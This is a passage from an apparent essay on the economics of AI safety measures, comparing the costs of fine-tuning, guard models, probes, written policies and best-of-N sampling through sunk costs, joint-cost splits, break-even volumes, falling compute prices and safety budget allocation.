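One unit is the compute needed to run one block forwards over the training data. Training a block takes 3 units, which covers the forward and backward passes. For a 32-block model, a full search with ten trials therefore takes 960 units. Training only four blocks in each trial reduces this to 244, including the final run. The total can't fall below a tenth of the full search, because the final run alone takes 96 units.

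### Different costs for different decisions

Economists argued about similar boundaries long before language models existed. John Maurice Clark's *Studies in the Economics of Overhead Costs* (1923) examines costs that a business can't easily trace to one unit of output, unlike the cost of the leather in a pair of shoes. Clark concluded that "there is no one correct usage" of the word "cost", because different decisions require different figures. The title of his ninth chapter, "Different Costs for Different Purposes", became the usual name for this principle.

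Clark illustrated this with an imaginary factory whose managers face nine decisions, from whether to build it to whether to abandon it. Five of them have close counterparts in safety work.

| Clark's factory | Counterpart for a safety method | Costs to count |
|---|---|---|
| Build a new plant | Choose between fine-tuning and a filter before starting either | All future costs that differ between the two |
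| Change the method of production | Replace a fine-tuned model with a filter | The filter's costs, minus any savings from no longer maintaining the fine-tuned model |
| Add a side product | Add safety examples to a training run that will happen anyway | The cost of the run with the examples, minus its cost without them |
| Abandon the plant | Stop using a guard model | The chips and upkeep that this would free |
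| Work out the income available for dividends | Report last year's safety spending | A share of everything the company used up that year |

A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. For an existing plant, Clark defined it as the original investment minus the salvage value, which is what the owner could still get for the plant and equipment. An avoidable cost is one the owner can still escape by choosing differently.

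Suppose the company has already spent $16,349 on fine-tuning when a new attack gets past its model. Retraining would cost $5,000, and a filter that stops the attack equally well would cost $4,000 over the same period, including the compute it uses. The company should choose the filter. The $16,349 is gone either way, so it isn't a reason to retrain.

Researchers should include the $16,349 when they compare the two methods for readers who own neither. The TPC's rules similarly require sellers to price every system as a new purchase.

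Chips that a company already owns are only partly a sunk cost, because they still have other uses. DeepSeek therefore has good reason to value its chip-hours at a rental price even if it paid no rent. The price it paid for the chips years earlier doesn't affect whether another training run is worthwhile.

### How long the training lasts

Amortization spreads a fixed cost over the period in which the company benefits from it. If the company expects a steady number of requests, the charge per request is:

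(fixed cost − value left at the end) ÷ (months of use × requests per month)

If the company serves a million requests per month and the safety training has no value left at the end of the period, the $16,349 comes to 0.14 cents per request over a year, or 0.54 cents over three months. The company therefore has to estimate both how long the training will last and how many requests it will serve.

The period over which training costs are spread can be short. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* suggests that developers may replace models too soon to recover the cost of developing them. It treats leading models as infrastructure that loses value rapidly, and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook within three months. A business that runs an open model for an internal task may keep it much longer. Safety training can become outdated before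 the model does if attackers find a way around it or the company changes its policy.

Some of the work remains useful when the company changes models, so it shouldn't spread every item over the same period.

| Item | What happens when the company replaces its chat model |
|---|---|
| Safety examples | It can reuse most of them after checking that they still suit the new model |
| Changes to the weights | It usually has to train again |
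| Separate guard model | It can keep the guard, but should test it on the new model's answers |
| Probe | It has to retrain the probe, because the new model's activations differ |
| Verifier that scores every next token | It can keep the verifier only if the new model divides text into the same tokens |
| LARA's weight on harm | It has to recalculate the weight from the new model's answers |

If the company replaced its model every three months and reused only the safety answers, it would spend about $61,600 on fine-tuning in a year. If it could also halve the engineering and red-teaming for the three later models by reusing code and attacks, the total would be about $40,600. Both totals are well above $16,349 but less than four times the cost of the first project.

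If a separate guard model works with four successive chat models, the company can spread its training cost over all four. A comparison on a single chat model leaves out this advantage. A probe uses far less compute per request, but the company has to pay to train a new one for each chat model.

### Dividing the cost of a shared run

Developers usually mix safety examples with general ones during post-training, so the same run teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, answer ordinary questions and follow a format. Economists call the cost of such a run a joint cost, because the company pays once for several products.

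In *Allocation Of Costs Among Products* (1943), the Committee on Price Determination noted that its earlier chapters had assumed a single-product business to simplify the analysis. A safety paper that attributes the full cost of a post-training run to safety likewise assumes that the run has only one product.

Better records solve only part of the problem. Edwards observed in *Rationale of Cost Accounting* that accountants call a cost "direct" if it is worth tracing to a particular unit, so the category depends on how hard the book-keeping is. A company can record what it paid people to write refusals, but it can't trace the cost of setting up the training software to the refusals alone, because the ordinary answers need that software too.

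Suppose the company would pay $100,000 to train only for helpfulness and $40,000 to train only for safety. Training for both together costs $110,000, because they share $30,000 of set-up. There are several reasonable ways to divide the $110,000:

- The stand-alone cost is what each goal would cost by itself. Safety costs $40,000 and helpfulness $100,000, but these add up to $30,000 more than the company spent.
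- The incremental cost is what each goal adds to the other. Safety adds $10,000 and helpfulness $70,000, which leaves $30,000 that belongs to neither.
- The Shapley split, which comes from game theory, averages what each goal adds over every order in which the company could have introduced them. Safety adds $40,000 if it comes first and $10,000 if it comes second, for an average of $25,000. Helpfulness gets the other $85,000.
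- A split by the number of training examples would give safety $22,000 if 20% of them were about safety, as in Kim and Kim's experiments.

The Shapley split allocates the whole cost and applies the same rule to both goals, which makes it attractive for annual accounts. But each goal's share depends on how the company defines its goals. If helpfulness counted as two goals, chat and coding, three goals would share the $30,000 set-up and safety's share would fall from $25,000 to $20,000, even though the model and training data would be the same.

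Clark's principle helps to choose between these figures. A company that will train for helpfulness anyway should count the incremental $10,000 and any loss of capability when it decides whether to add safety. A company that has downloaded a helpful model and only needs to make it safer faces the stand-alone cost of $40,000. The Shapley split suits neither decision, because neither company has a choice that would save exactly $25,000.

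A business might instead use market prices to divide the cost. Clark describes John Stuart Mill's account of joint products, in which competition keeps the total income from them close to their total cost, while the price of each depends on demand. Market prices don't help much here, because chatbot companies don't sell refusals separately from answers.

Inference-time methods, such as Chittepu and colleagues' best-of-20, have joint costs too. If a company already draws twenty answers to improve quality, the only added costs of safety are the harm scorer and the work of setting its weight. If it draws them only for safety, it should count all the extra answers as a safety cost.

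### Fixed costs on the inference side

The company should also check that the cost of an inference-time method includes labels, failed runs and calibration. Google's researchers tried about 2,500 probe designs in one automated search, so a method with a small cost per request can still take a long time to develop.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured part of this preparation for a method that combines training and inference. They observed that ordinary RLHF trains a model as if the server will return its first answer, although many servers generate several answers and choose one. They therefore adjusted the training to match how the server would choose.

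They also considered attackers who ask for the same thing N times and keep the most harmful answer. To resist them, a model has to improve its worst answers, even if its average answer stays the same. InfAlign trains for this in three steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw 100 answers from the starting model and score them with a reward model. The calibrated score u of a new answer is the share of the 100 that it beats, with ties counting as half.
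2. Transform the score to emphasise the answers that matter. For an attacker who keeps the worst of four answers, the researchers used −e^(−10u).
3. Train the model with reinforcement learning, using the transformed score as the reward.

The transformation strongly rewards the model for avoiding its worst answers. Raising an answer from the bottom of the ranking to the tenth percentile increases the reward by 0.63, while raising it from the middle to the top adds less than 0.01. In harmlessness tests, with a larger language model judging the wins, InfAlign improved the win rate against such attacks by up to 5% over the best competing method.

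Balashankar and colleagues estimate from the number of passes through the model that calibration took about 29% of total training time. Calibration needs 100 forward passes per prompt. The rest of training was equivalent to 80 rounds, each with a forward pass and a backward pass that takes twice as much compute, so it used as much compute as 240 forward passes. Calibration's share of the total is therefore 100 ÷ 340, or 29%. Calibration adds 42% to the compute used by the rest of training.

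That estimate assumes that time is proportional to the number of operations. Generating answers one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than training does, so calibration could take a larger share of the actual chip-hours. The estimate also leaves out the reward models, which the researchers trained on 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Ordinary RLHF needs reward models too, so leaving them out affects the total cost much more than the comparison between the two methods.

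More accurate calibration quickly becomes expensive. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the calibrated score for a prompt is no more than:

√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2K)

Here K is the number of answers drawn. With 100 answers, the error is at most 0.14 with 95% probability. Halving this bound would take 400 answers, and calibration would then make up 62.5% of the training compute.

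The company only needs to calibrate once per prompt, and it can reuse the results if it changes N, because the ranking of the starting model's answers stays the same. It might not need to retrain either. In tests of helpfulness, models trained for best-of-two or best-of-four still beat the competing methods when the server drew 32 answers. But a new starting model would require new calibration, so calibration counts as a cost that recurs with every replacement.

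### The cost of changing the rules

A company may change its policy several times while it uses the same model. It might start to allow medical questions it used to refuse, or need to block a newly discovered kind of fraud. A comparison based on a single fixed policy leaves out the cost of these revisions.

If the policy is part of the chat model's training, the company has to write new examples, retrain the model, and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. Retraining a separate classifier is less risky because the chat model's weights don't change. It also takes little computation. Training the company's one-billion-parameter guard three times over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 180,000 TFLOP, or a seventh of the chat model's fine-tuning run. The chips would cost less than $1, while checking the labels at 50 cents per example would cost $5,000.

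According to OpenAI, a traditional classifier learns a policy's boundary only from thousands of examples that people have labelled. When the policy changes, some of those labels become wrong, which can require a lot of relabelling. Safety Reasoner avoids much of this relabelling because it takes the policy itself as input.

Other developers can use written policies in the same way. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces rules for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for the company's open safety models. Developers can edit these prompts to suit their own services.

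This flexibility has its own fixed cost. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. A company that downloads one of the open versions doesn't pay for that training, but it still needs labelled examples to test whether an edited policy works as intended, because a small change in wording could fix one mistake and cause several others.

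Editing the classifier's policy also leaves the chat model unchanged. A stricter policy can block answers that the chat model still gives. But OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies, so a more permissive classifier policy can't make the chat model answer questions it has learned to refuse. OpenAI would have to retrain the chat model for that, whichever kind of classifier it used.

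For changes that a classifier can enforce, the best choice depends on how often the company makes them. The table uses invented costs and assumes equal safety and the same traffic throughout. Revising the chat model costs $10,000 each time, compared with $3,000 for the small classifier and $500 for the written policy. Running the small classifier costs $500 a month, and running the reasoning model that reads the policy costs $2,500 a month.

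| Revisions per year | Retrain the chat model | Retrain a small classifier | Edit a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $30,500 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $18,000 | $32,000 |
| 12 | $120,000 | $42,000 | $36,000 |

With these prices, the written policy becomes cheaper than the small classifier at ten revisions per year. A company could also start with a written policy while the rules are changing, use the reasoning model's judgements to help label examples, and train a small classifier once the policy settles. It would then pay the higher running cost only while it needed the flexibility.

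## Deployment volume and the break-even point

With the invented prices above, a written policy became cheaper than a small classifier at ten revisions a year. The company can do the same calculation for traffic. If a method has a fixed cost F and costs c for each request, then n requests cost F + cn. Fine-tuning usually has the higher fixed cost and best-of-N the higher per-request cost, so their totals are equal at the break-even volume:

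n* = (difference in fixed cost) ÷ (difference in per-request cost)

Best-of-N is cheaper at deployment volumes below n*, and fine-tuning is cheaper above it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives this formula for two models of equal quality. It adds that if one option has no higher training or inference cost than the other, and a lower cost in at least one of the two, it is cheaper at every volume, so there is no break-even point. SafeDPO may have had this advantage over LARA.

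### A worked example

This hypothetical example assumes that both methods make the company's eight-billion-parameter model equally safe and useful. The company fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens, about twice as many as in the earlier estimate. At 6P FLOPs per token, the fine-tuning takes 2.4 million TFLOP.

Under best-of-eight, the server writes seven extra answers of 500 tokens, which takes 56 TFLOP. The one-billion-parameter guard uses another 8 TFLOP to read all eight answers. Best-of-eight adds 64 TFLOP per request in total, so the two methods break even at 2.4 million ÷ 64, or 37,500 requests. (If the guard also rereads a 500-token request with each answer, the figure is about 33,000.) A service with a million requests a month would reach the break-even point in just over a day.

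Suppose that a chip costs $2.50 per hour and performs 400 useful TFLOP per second in both training and inference. The fine-tuning run then costs $4.17, and best-of-eight adds about 0.011 cents per request. The break-even volume is still 37,500 requests, because an operation costs the same in training and inference. But if fine-tuning also needs $500,000 of labels and staff time, the break-even volume rises to about 4.5 billion requests, which would take 375 years to reach at a million requests a month.

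The $500,000 is only the amount by which fine-tuning's labour costs exceed those of best-of-eight. If the guard needed as much labour as fine-tuning, the break-even volume would return to 37,500.

| Extra fixed cost of fine-tuning | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| $4.17 (computation only) | 37,500 requests |
| $1,319 (the extra cost in the company's earlier budget) | 12 million |
| $50,000 | 450 million |
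| $500,000 | 4.5 billion |

Using best-of-eight as the comparison also favors fine-tuning. If the company has the guard read only one finished answer, the added compute falls to 1 TFLOP per request. The methods then break even at 2.4 million requests on compute alone and at 288 billion with the $500,000 included. A service with 100 million requests a day would take almost eight years to reach the second figure. If a single pass of a small classifier gives the same protection, few companies could justify the labels on cost grounds.

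### Retraining and checking only part of the traffic

If the company trains k times and uses best-of-eight on a share s of its requests, the break-even volume changes by a factor of k/s. The table assumes that each training run costs $500,000.

| Number of trainings | All traffic checked | 10% checked | 1% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 billion | 45 billion | 450 billion |
| 4 | 18 billion | 180 billion | 1.8 trillion |
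| 12 | 54 billion | 540 billion | 5.4 trillion |

Choosing which requests to check also takes compute. If the guard reads one answer to every request and sends 5% of requests to best-of-eight, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 64, or 4.2 TFLOP per request. The break-even volume for a single training run is then about 69 billion requests, compared with 90 billion if selection took no compute.

Published break-even volumes also depend on the baseline used for comparison. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that decides how much extra generation each question gets. Fitting one version took about 30 million tokens. Compared with always using the maximum, that version saved 4,320 tokens per question and broke even after about 7,000 questions. Compared with the best fixed setting, a stronger baseline, it saved 2,150 tokens per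 question and broke even after about 14,000 questions.

An inference-time method can also have the higher fixed cost. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses a larger model's demonstrations to help a smaller one do tasks without fine-tuning. Its break-even formula divides the cost of collecting the demonstrations by the saving on each task.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Much of the research on this trade-off concerns model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and used the result to train a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Their rule is roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. It leaves out the compute the model will use after training, which Sardana and colleagues added to the calculation.

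"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process two trillion tokens in deployment. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on more data reaches the same quality and reduces lifetime compute by 17%. The extra training adds a fixed amount of compute, which the smaller model gradually offsets by using less compute per token.

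They also found that prices could matter more than operation counts. For a model of Chinchilla's size and the same two trillion tokens, ignoring later use wasted only 1.3% of compute but raised costs by 36%, because they assumed that chips use far less of their capacity when generating answers than when training. Converting operations to dollars therefore favoured more training, whereas in the company's example it favoured best-of-eight because labour dominated the fixed cost.

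Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a smaller model with extra inference compute could match one about 14 times larger. To make total compute equal, they gave the smaller model the compute it had saved in training. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number in pre-training, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by:

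M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R

With M at 14, their three values of R give very different allowances.

| Tokens in use ÷ tokens in pre-training | Multiple of ordinary inference compute |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The compute saved by training a smaller model can be used for extra search at inference. This saving is divided among all the questions the model answers, so each question gets less of it as volume grows. On competition mathematics, extra inference usually performed better on easy questions or at low volume, while the larger model usually performed better on hard questions or at high volume. A paper that reported only the low-volume results could make extra inference look much better than it would be in a busy service.

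Their comparison left out some of the compute the inference method needs. They sorted questions by difficulty using 2,048 answers to each, far more than any allowance in the table, and did not count this compute. They acknowledge the omission and suggest finding quicker ways to judge difficulty. The formula also has no term for training the verifier or for teaching the model to revise its answers.

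### How far the exchange goes

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* turns the trade-off into a rule for total spending. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can multiply one by ten if it divides the other by ten. It can get the same performance from 10 units of each, which reduces the total from 101 to 20. More generally, if β factors of ten in training replace α factors of ten in inference, the cheapest mix satisfies:

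α × inference compute = β × training compute

If α and β are equal, the laboratory should spend the same amount on training and inference. This rule assumes that the laboratory knows demand in advance and can keep trading training compute for inference compute at the same rate. The rule applies to the compute for a whole model, so it doesn't imply that a company should spend equally on safety training and filters.

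The rate comes from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated that most techniques could cut either training or inference compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. For repeated sampling, the tradeoff depended on how easy it was to check answers. When checking was easy, a developer could cut training compute by a factor of up to 1,000 by increasing inference compute by a factor of a million. When checking was hard, the limit was a tenfold cut in training compute for about 28 times the inference compute. Safety is probably closer to the hard case, because no simple test can confirm that an open-ended answer is harmless.

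Later evidence broadly supports the estimate for pre-training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models on a test of graduate-level science. One model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the performance that a model with ten times its training compute reached with 111,300. MIRI puts this difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts give a ratio of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

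Reinforcement learning seems to have a much worse exchange rate. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Under Epoch AI's rule, that makes β twice α, so the mix that uses the least total compute would spend twice as much on inference as on reinforcement learning.

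The newest work, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), also treats the number of answers drawn as the developer's choice. It gives each model the same inference budget per token, so a budget that is enough for one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model is enough for ten from a seven-billion-parameter model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 small models and concluded that developers who plan to sample repeatedly should train much smaller models on far more data than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule suggests.

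That result is hard to apply to safety. Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any of the k answers is correct, which assumes a verifier that always finds the correct one. The verifiers in Wachi and colleagues' experiments sometimes chose a harmful answer over safe ones. Roberts and colleagues also fix the budget per token served, so their calculation leaves out the number of requests and can't give a break-even volume. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) explicitly includes the verifier's quality in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, extra inference beats extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

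### Moving best-of-N into the weights

Instead of drawing N answers for every request, a company can train the model so that a single answer resembles the one the verifier would have chosen. Researchers call this best-of-N distillation, and it turns most of the per-request cost into a fixed cost.

Distillation is meant to give the model's first answer the same distribution as the best of eight answers. If no two answers have the same score, one answer falls within the lowest-scoring share u of the model's usual answers with probability u, and all eight do with probability u⁸. On average, the best of eight therefore scores higher than 8/9, or about 89%, of single answers.

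*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) does this with reinforcement learning. It penalizes the model both for rarely giving answers that best-of-N would often give and for often giving answers that best-of-N would rarely give. It also updates the starting point as the model improves, so each round builds on the last. If a model already matches best-of-four, the better of two of its answers is equivalent to best-of-eight, because (u⁴)² = u⁸. With perfect training, six rounds of best-of-two would reach best-of-64 using 12 answers per prompt. *Faster WIND* (2024) aims to speed up this repeated distillation.

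The simplest version for the company would be to draw eight answers to each of 50,000 requests, keep the best, and fine-tune on those. Writing and scoring the answers takes 3.6 million TFLOP. If each request and its chosen answer together have 1,000 tokens, training on them once takes another 2.4 million. The total of 6 million TFLOP equals the compute that best-of-eight adds over 93,750 requests. The guard's choices replace most of the human labels, so the labour cost might be $50,000 instead of $500,000. That would put the break-even volume at 450 million requests. If the company has been running best-of-eight and has kept suitable answers, it has already done the first 3.6 million TFLOP of computation.

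These figures hold only if the distilled model is as safe as the system it copies. The model learns the guard's mistakes in training, and its single answer may be vulnerable to an attack unlike any of the 50,000 requests, even when checking eight new answers would have caught it. The company also can no longer change the weight on harm without retraining. As a precaution, it could still run the guard once on each answer, which would take 1 TFLOP instead of 64.

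### Uncertain demand and short lives

Few companies know how many requests they will serve. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of serving one billion and a 20% chance of serving 30 billion. The average is 6.8 billion, which is above the break-even volume of 4.5 billion, so fine-tuning saves about $256,000 on average compared with best-of-eight. But there is an 80% chance that it costs about $389,000 more. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* makes the same distinction between the expected saving and the probability of any saving. A large laboratory with many products might base its decision on the average, but a small company might not survive the likely loss.

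The company can also start with best-of-eight and fine-tune only if demand continues past the first billion requests. This plan has the lowest expected cost of the three.

| Plan | Expected cost of safety |
|---|---|
| Best-of-eight throughout | $756,000 |
| Fine-tune before release | $500,000 |
| Best-of-eight first, then fine-tune if demand is high | $211,000 |

Waiting makes sense here because the company can stop using best-of-eight at any time but can't recover money spent on labels. If best-of-eight were less safe, the company would also have to account for the harm done during the first billion requests.

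A short model lifetime can prevent fine-tuning from breaking even. The company needs about 12 million requests a day to serve 4.5 billion in a year. If it replaces the model after three months and has to pay the full cost again, it needs 50 million a day. Reusing the labels would reduce the second bill.

### Falling prices

Best-of-eight has another advantage if compute gets cheaper, because the company pays for most of it later. If the per-request cost falls 13-fold a year, it is 13⁻ᵗ of today's cost after t years. At constant volume, adding up this cost over the whole future gives:

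1 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.39 years at today's price

Serving the model forever would therefore cost no more than serving it for about 20 weeks at today's price. However long the model stayed in service, fine-tuning would recover its $500,000 only if it replaced best-of-eight on at least 11.5 billion requests a year.

The 13-fold rate comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a science test fell from 30 cents per question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months, because a newer, much cheaper model could match that score.

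That is a poor guide for a company that keeps the same model and guard. The company benefits from better chips and serving software, but not from the new models that account for much of the fall. Roodman and Bye say the decline is six times faster than the decline in the price of compute. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, compute gets only about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Switching to a newer model could save more, but the company might then have to repeat the safety training.

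Even for a fixed score, the price decline slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls 75-fold a year when models first reach a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may at first charge a premium that competition then removes. The rate also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

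| Fall in per-request cost each year | All future cost, in years at today's price | Requests per year needed for fine-tuning to break even eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 | 1.8 billion |
| 4.7-fold | 0.65 | 7.0 billion |
| 13-fold | 0.39 | 11.5 billion |
| 75-fold | 0.23 | 19.4 billion |

Volume is unlikely to stay constant while prices fall this quickly. If volume triples every year, a 13-fold yearly fall in price reduces the yearly bill only 4.3-fold, and all future cost equals 0.68 years of spending at today's rate instead of 0.39. The same benchmark score may also mean less protection over time, because attackers can use cheaper and better models too. The company may have to sample more answers or use a larger guard model to stay equally safe.

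Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much these price declines matter. Ord argues that most future gains from reinforcement learning will require longer reasoning and therefore higher deployment costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, and that his estimate is based on limited data. Both points can hold for safety, since the protection a company needs this year may remain expensive even if last year's becomes very cheap.

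### What an average cost per request hides

Electricity companies have long compared power stations by levelized cost, which spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it will produce. The calculation includes interest because the owner pays for the plant before it earns anything. The company could treat fine-tuning the same way. Over three years at 10% interest, the $500,000 cost becomes a charge of about $201,000 a year, instead of $167,000 without interest. If requests arrive evenly over those years, this raises the break-even volume from 4.5 billion to 5.4 billion.

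The economist Paul Joskow objected in *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies* (2011) that this average treats all electricity as equally valuable. His longer draft (2010) compares a plant that can run whenever its owner wants with a wind turbine that produces only at off-peak times. In his example, electricity sells for $90 per megawatt-hour at peak times and $40 off-peak. The figures are for one megawatt of capacity over a year.

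| | Controllable plant | Wind turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 7,884 megawatt-hours | 2,628 megawatt-hours |
| Cost | $457,680 | $150,000 |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $58 | $57 |
| Revenue | $465,360 | $105,120 |
| Profit or loss | $7,680 profit | $44,880 loss |

The turbine has the slightly lower levelized cost but loses money. If it produced all its output at peak times, it would make a profit of about $87,000 at the same levelized cost. Joskow accepts levelized cost for comparing plants that produce at the same times, which is what regulated utilities originally used it for.

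Requests differ in value too. Suppose two filters each cost $1,000 per million requests and prevent 1,000 harmful answers. The first prevents ten answers that would have caused serious harm, and the second prevents 100. If the company values preventing a serious harm at $1,000 and a minor one at $1, the second filter is worth about nine times as much as the first, even though both have the same average cost per request and per harmful answer prevented.

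A company can choose when to run an inference-time method. At 4.5 billion requests, fine-tuning and best-of-eight both cost about $500,000, or 0.011 cents per request. But if nearly all the serious risk comes from an easily identified 1% of requests, such as those to a chemistry service, the company could run best-of-eight on those alone for about $5,000. Fine-tuning would still cost about $500,000, but it still applies to dangerous requests that arrive where nobody expected them, and at busy times when the company might be tempted to switch best-of-eight off.

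## What the accounts imply for laboratories' safety spending

A laboratory usually has to divide a budget among safety training, filters, testing and research, rather than choose one safeguard for one model. Economists' standard rule is to spend each additional dollar where it reduces risk most, until the last dollar spent on each safeguard achieves the same reduction.

The invented figures below show how many serious harmful answers each successive $100,000 would prevent.

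| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| Filters | 300 | 150 | 100 |

A laboratory with $100,000 should spend it all on fine-tuning. With $300,000, it should spend $200,000 on fine-tuning and $100,000 on filters. This split prevents 1,000 harmful answers, while spending everything on fine-tuning would prevent only 750. A paper that compared only the first $100,000 spent on each method would correctly rank fine-tuning higher, but a laboratory that relied on that ranking to divide a larger budget would prevent fewer harmful answers than it could.

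In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) applies the same rule to a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At the best division, moving a little compute from one use to another brings no improvement. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, so raising safety research from 5% to 10% of compute increases the rate of learning by only about a fifth.

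The rule works only if the laboratory can measure what each safeguard achieves, knows how the safeguards affect each other, and knows what its compute costs.

### Risks that are too rare to measure

A test with 1,000 attacks can easily show that a filter cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 5%. But if a filter halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the laboratory would probably see no catastrophe in ten years with or without the filter. It would have to rely on judgement to estimate the filter's benefit.

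A laboratory can sometimes decide where to get compute for safety research without knowing the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Gan models whether compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers is cheaper if, once capability research is finished, customers could use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's compute. Gan took the main risk figures from a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Lowering that chance to 25% didn't change the threshold.

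However, the threshold depended heavily on how quickly Gan assumed customers' benefit from extra compute diminishes. It fell to 42.9% under one assumption and rose to 239.9% under another. Since customers can't use more than 100% of the compute, capability research is always the cheaper source under the second assumption. A laboratory might therefore learn more from studying its customers than from refining its estimate of catastrophe.

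The timing of safety spending also matters. In Gan's scenario, devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety research cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A plan that started with more than a third of compute and then tapered off cut the chance to 51.0%, with the same loss of service to customers. Early research did more because it reduced all the later risks. These percentages illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

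### Two safeguards that each miss 10%

Economists call two products substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Safeguards can be either, depending on whether they fail on the same attacks.

Suppose a fine-tuned model and a filter would each miss 10% of attacks if used alone. If their failures are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 10%. In between, the share that both miss is:

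m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here m is the share that each misses alone, and r is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that get past both, out of 1,000 | Extra attacks the second safeguard stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

If the laboratory counts only attacks stopped, these safeguards are substitutes even when their failures are independent. The filter would stop 900 attacks by itself but stops only 90 more once the model is fine-tuned. If the two safeguards cost the same, the laboratory pays at least ten times as much for each attack the second one stops as for each attack the first one stops.

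The answer changes if the laboratory must keep its miss rate below 2%. Neither safeguard can do that alone, but together they can if the correlation is below about 0.11. For this purpose they are complements, and the laboratory needs the cheapest combination that meets the limit. Some safeguards also make others more effective. In McDonald and colleagues' tests on image models, for example, adversarial training made extra inference compute more effective.

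The two safeguards may miss some of the same attacks, since developers may train both on similar examples and a determined attacker will keep searching for a request that gets past both. But Anthropic's probe and classifier, for example, tended to make different mistakes. Researchers can measure how much the failures overlap by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately and then against both together.

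Overlap also affects the budget in the first table, which credited the filters with preventing all 300 harmful answers. If fine-tuning had already prevented half of them, the first $100,000 of filters would prevent only 150 more. The laboratory should still divide its $300,000 in the same way, but it would prevent 850 harmful answers instead of 1,000.

### Where the compute money goes

A per-request safeguard's effect on a laboratory's budget depends partly on how much the laboratory spends answering requests. Epoch AI has compared spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two rows of the table add a hypothetical safeguard that increases inference compute by 10%. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the periods differ.

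| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 270 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Safeguard as a share of all expenses | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The same safeguard would take about nine times as large a share of spending at Anthropic as at Z.ai. The money for a 1% increase in research compute would pay for a 1.5% overhead on inference at Anthropic, 3.7% at MiniMax and 20% at Z.ai.

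Low inference spending often means low traffic, and below the break-even volume an inference-time method is cheaper than a training-time one. But a small bill doesn't show that a per-request safeguard is good value, and the split between training and inference spending can change quickly as a company gains customers.

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative". It estimated the direct cost of serving customers from press reports of revenue and a 40% gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after that cost, and treated the entire cost as inference compute. Later accounts suggest the result is close. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that serving paying customers took up at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, compared with 40% in Epoch AI's figures. For the first half of 2026, the maximum was 27%.

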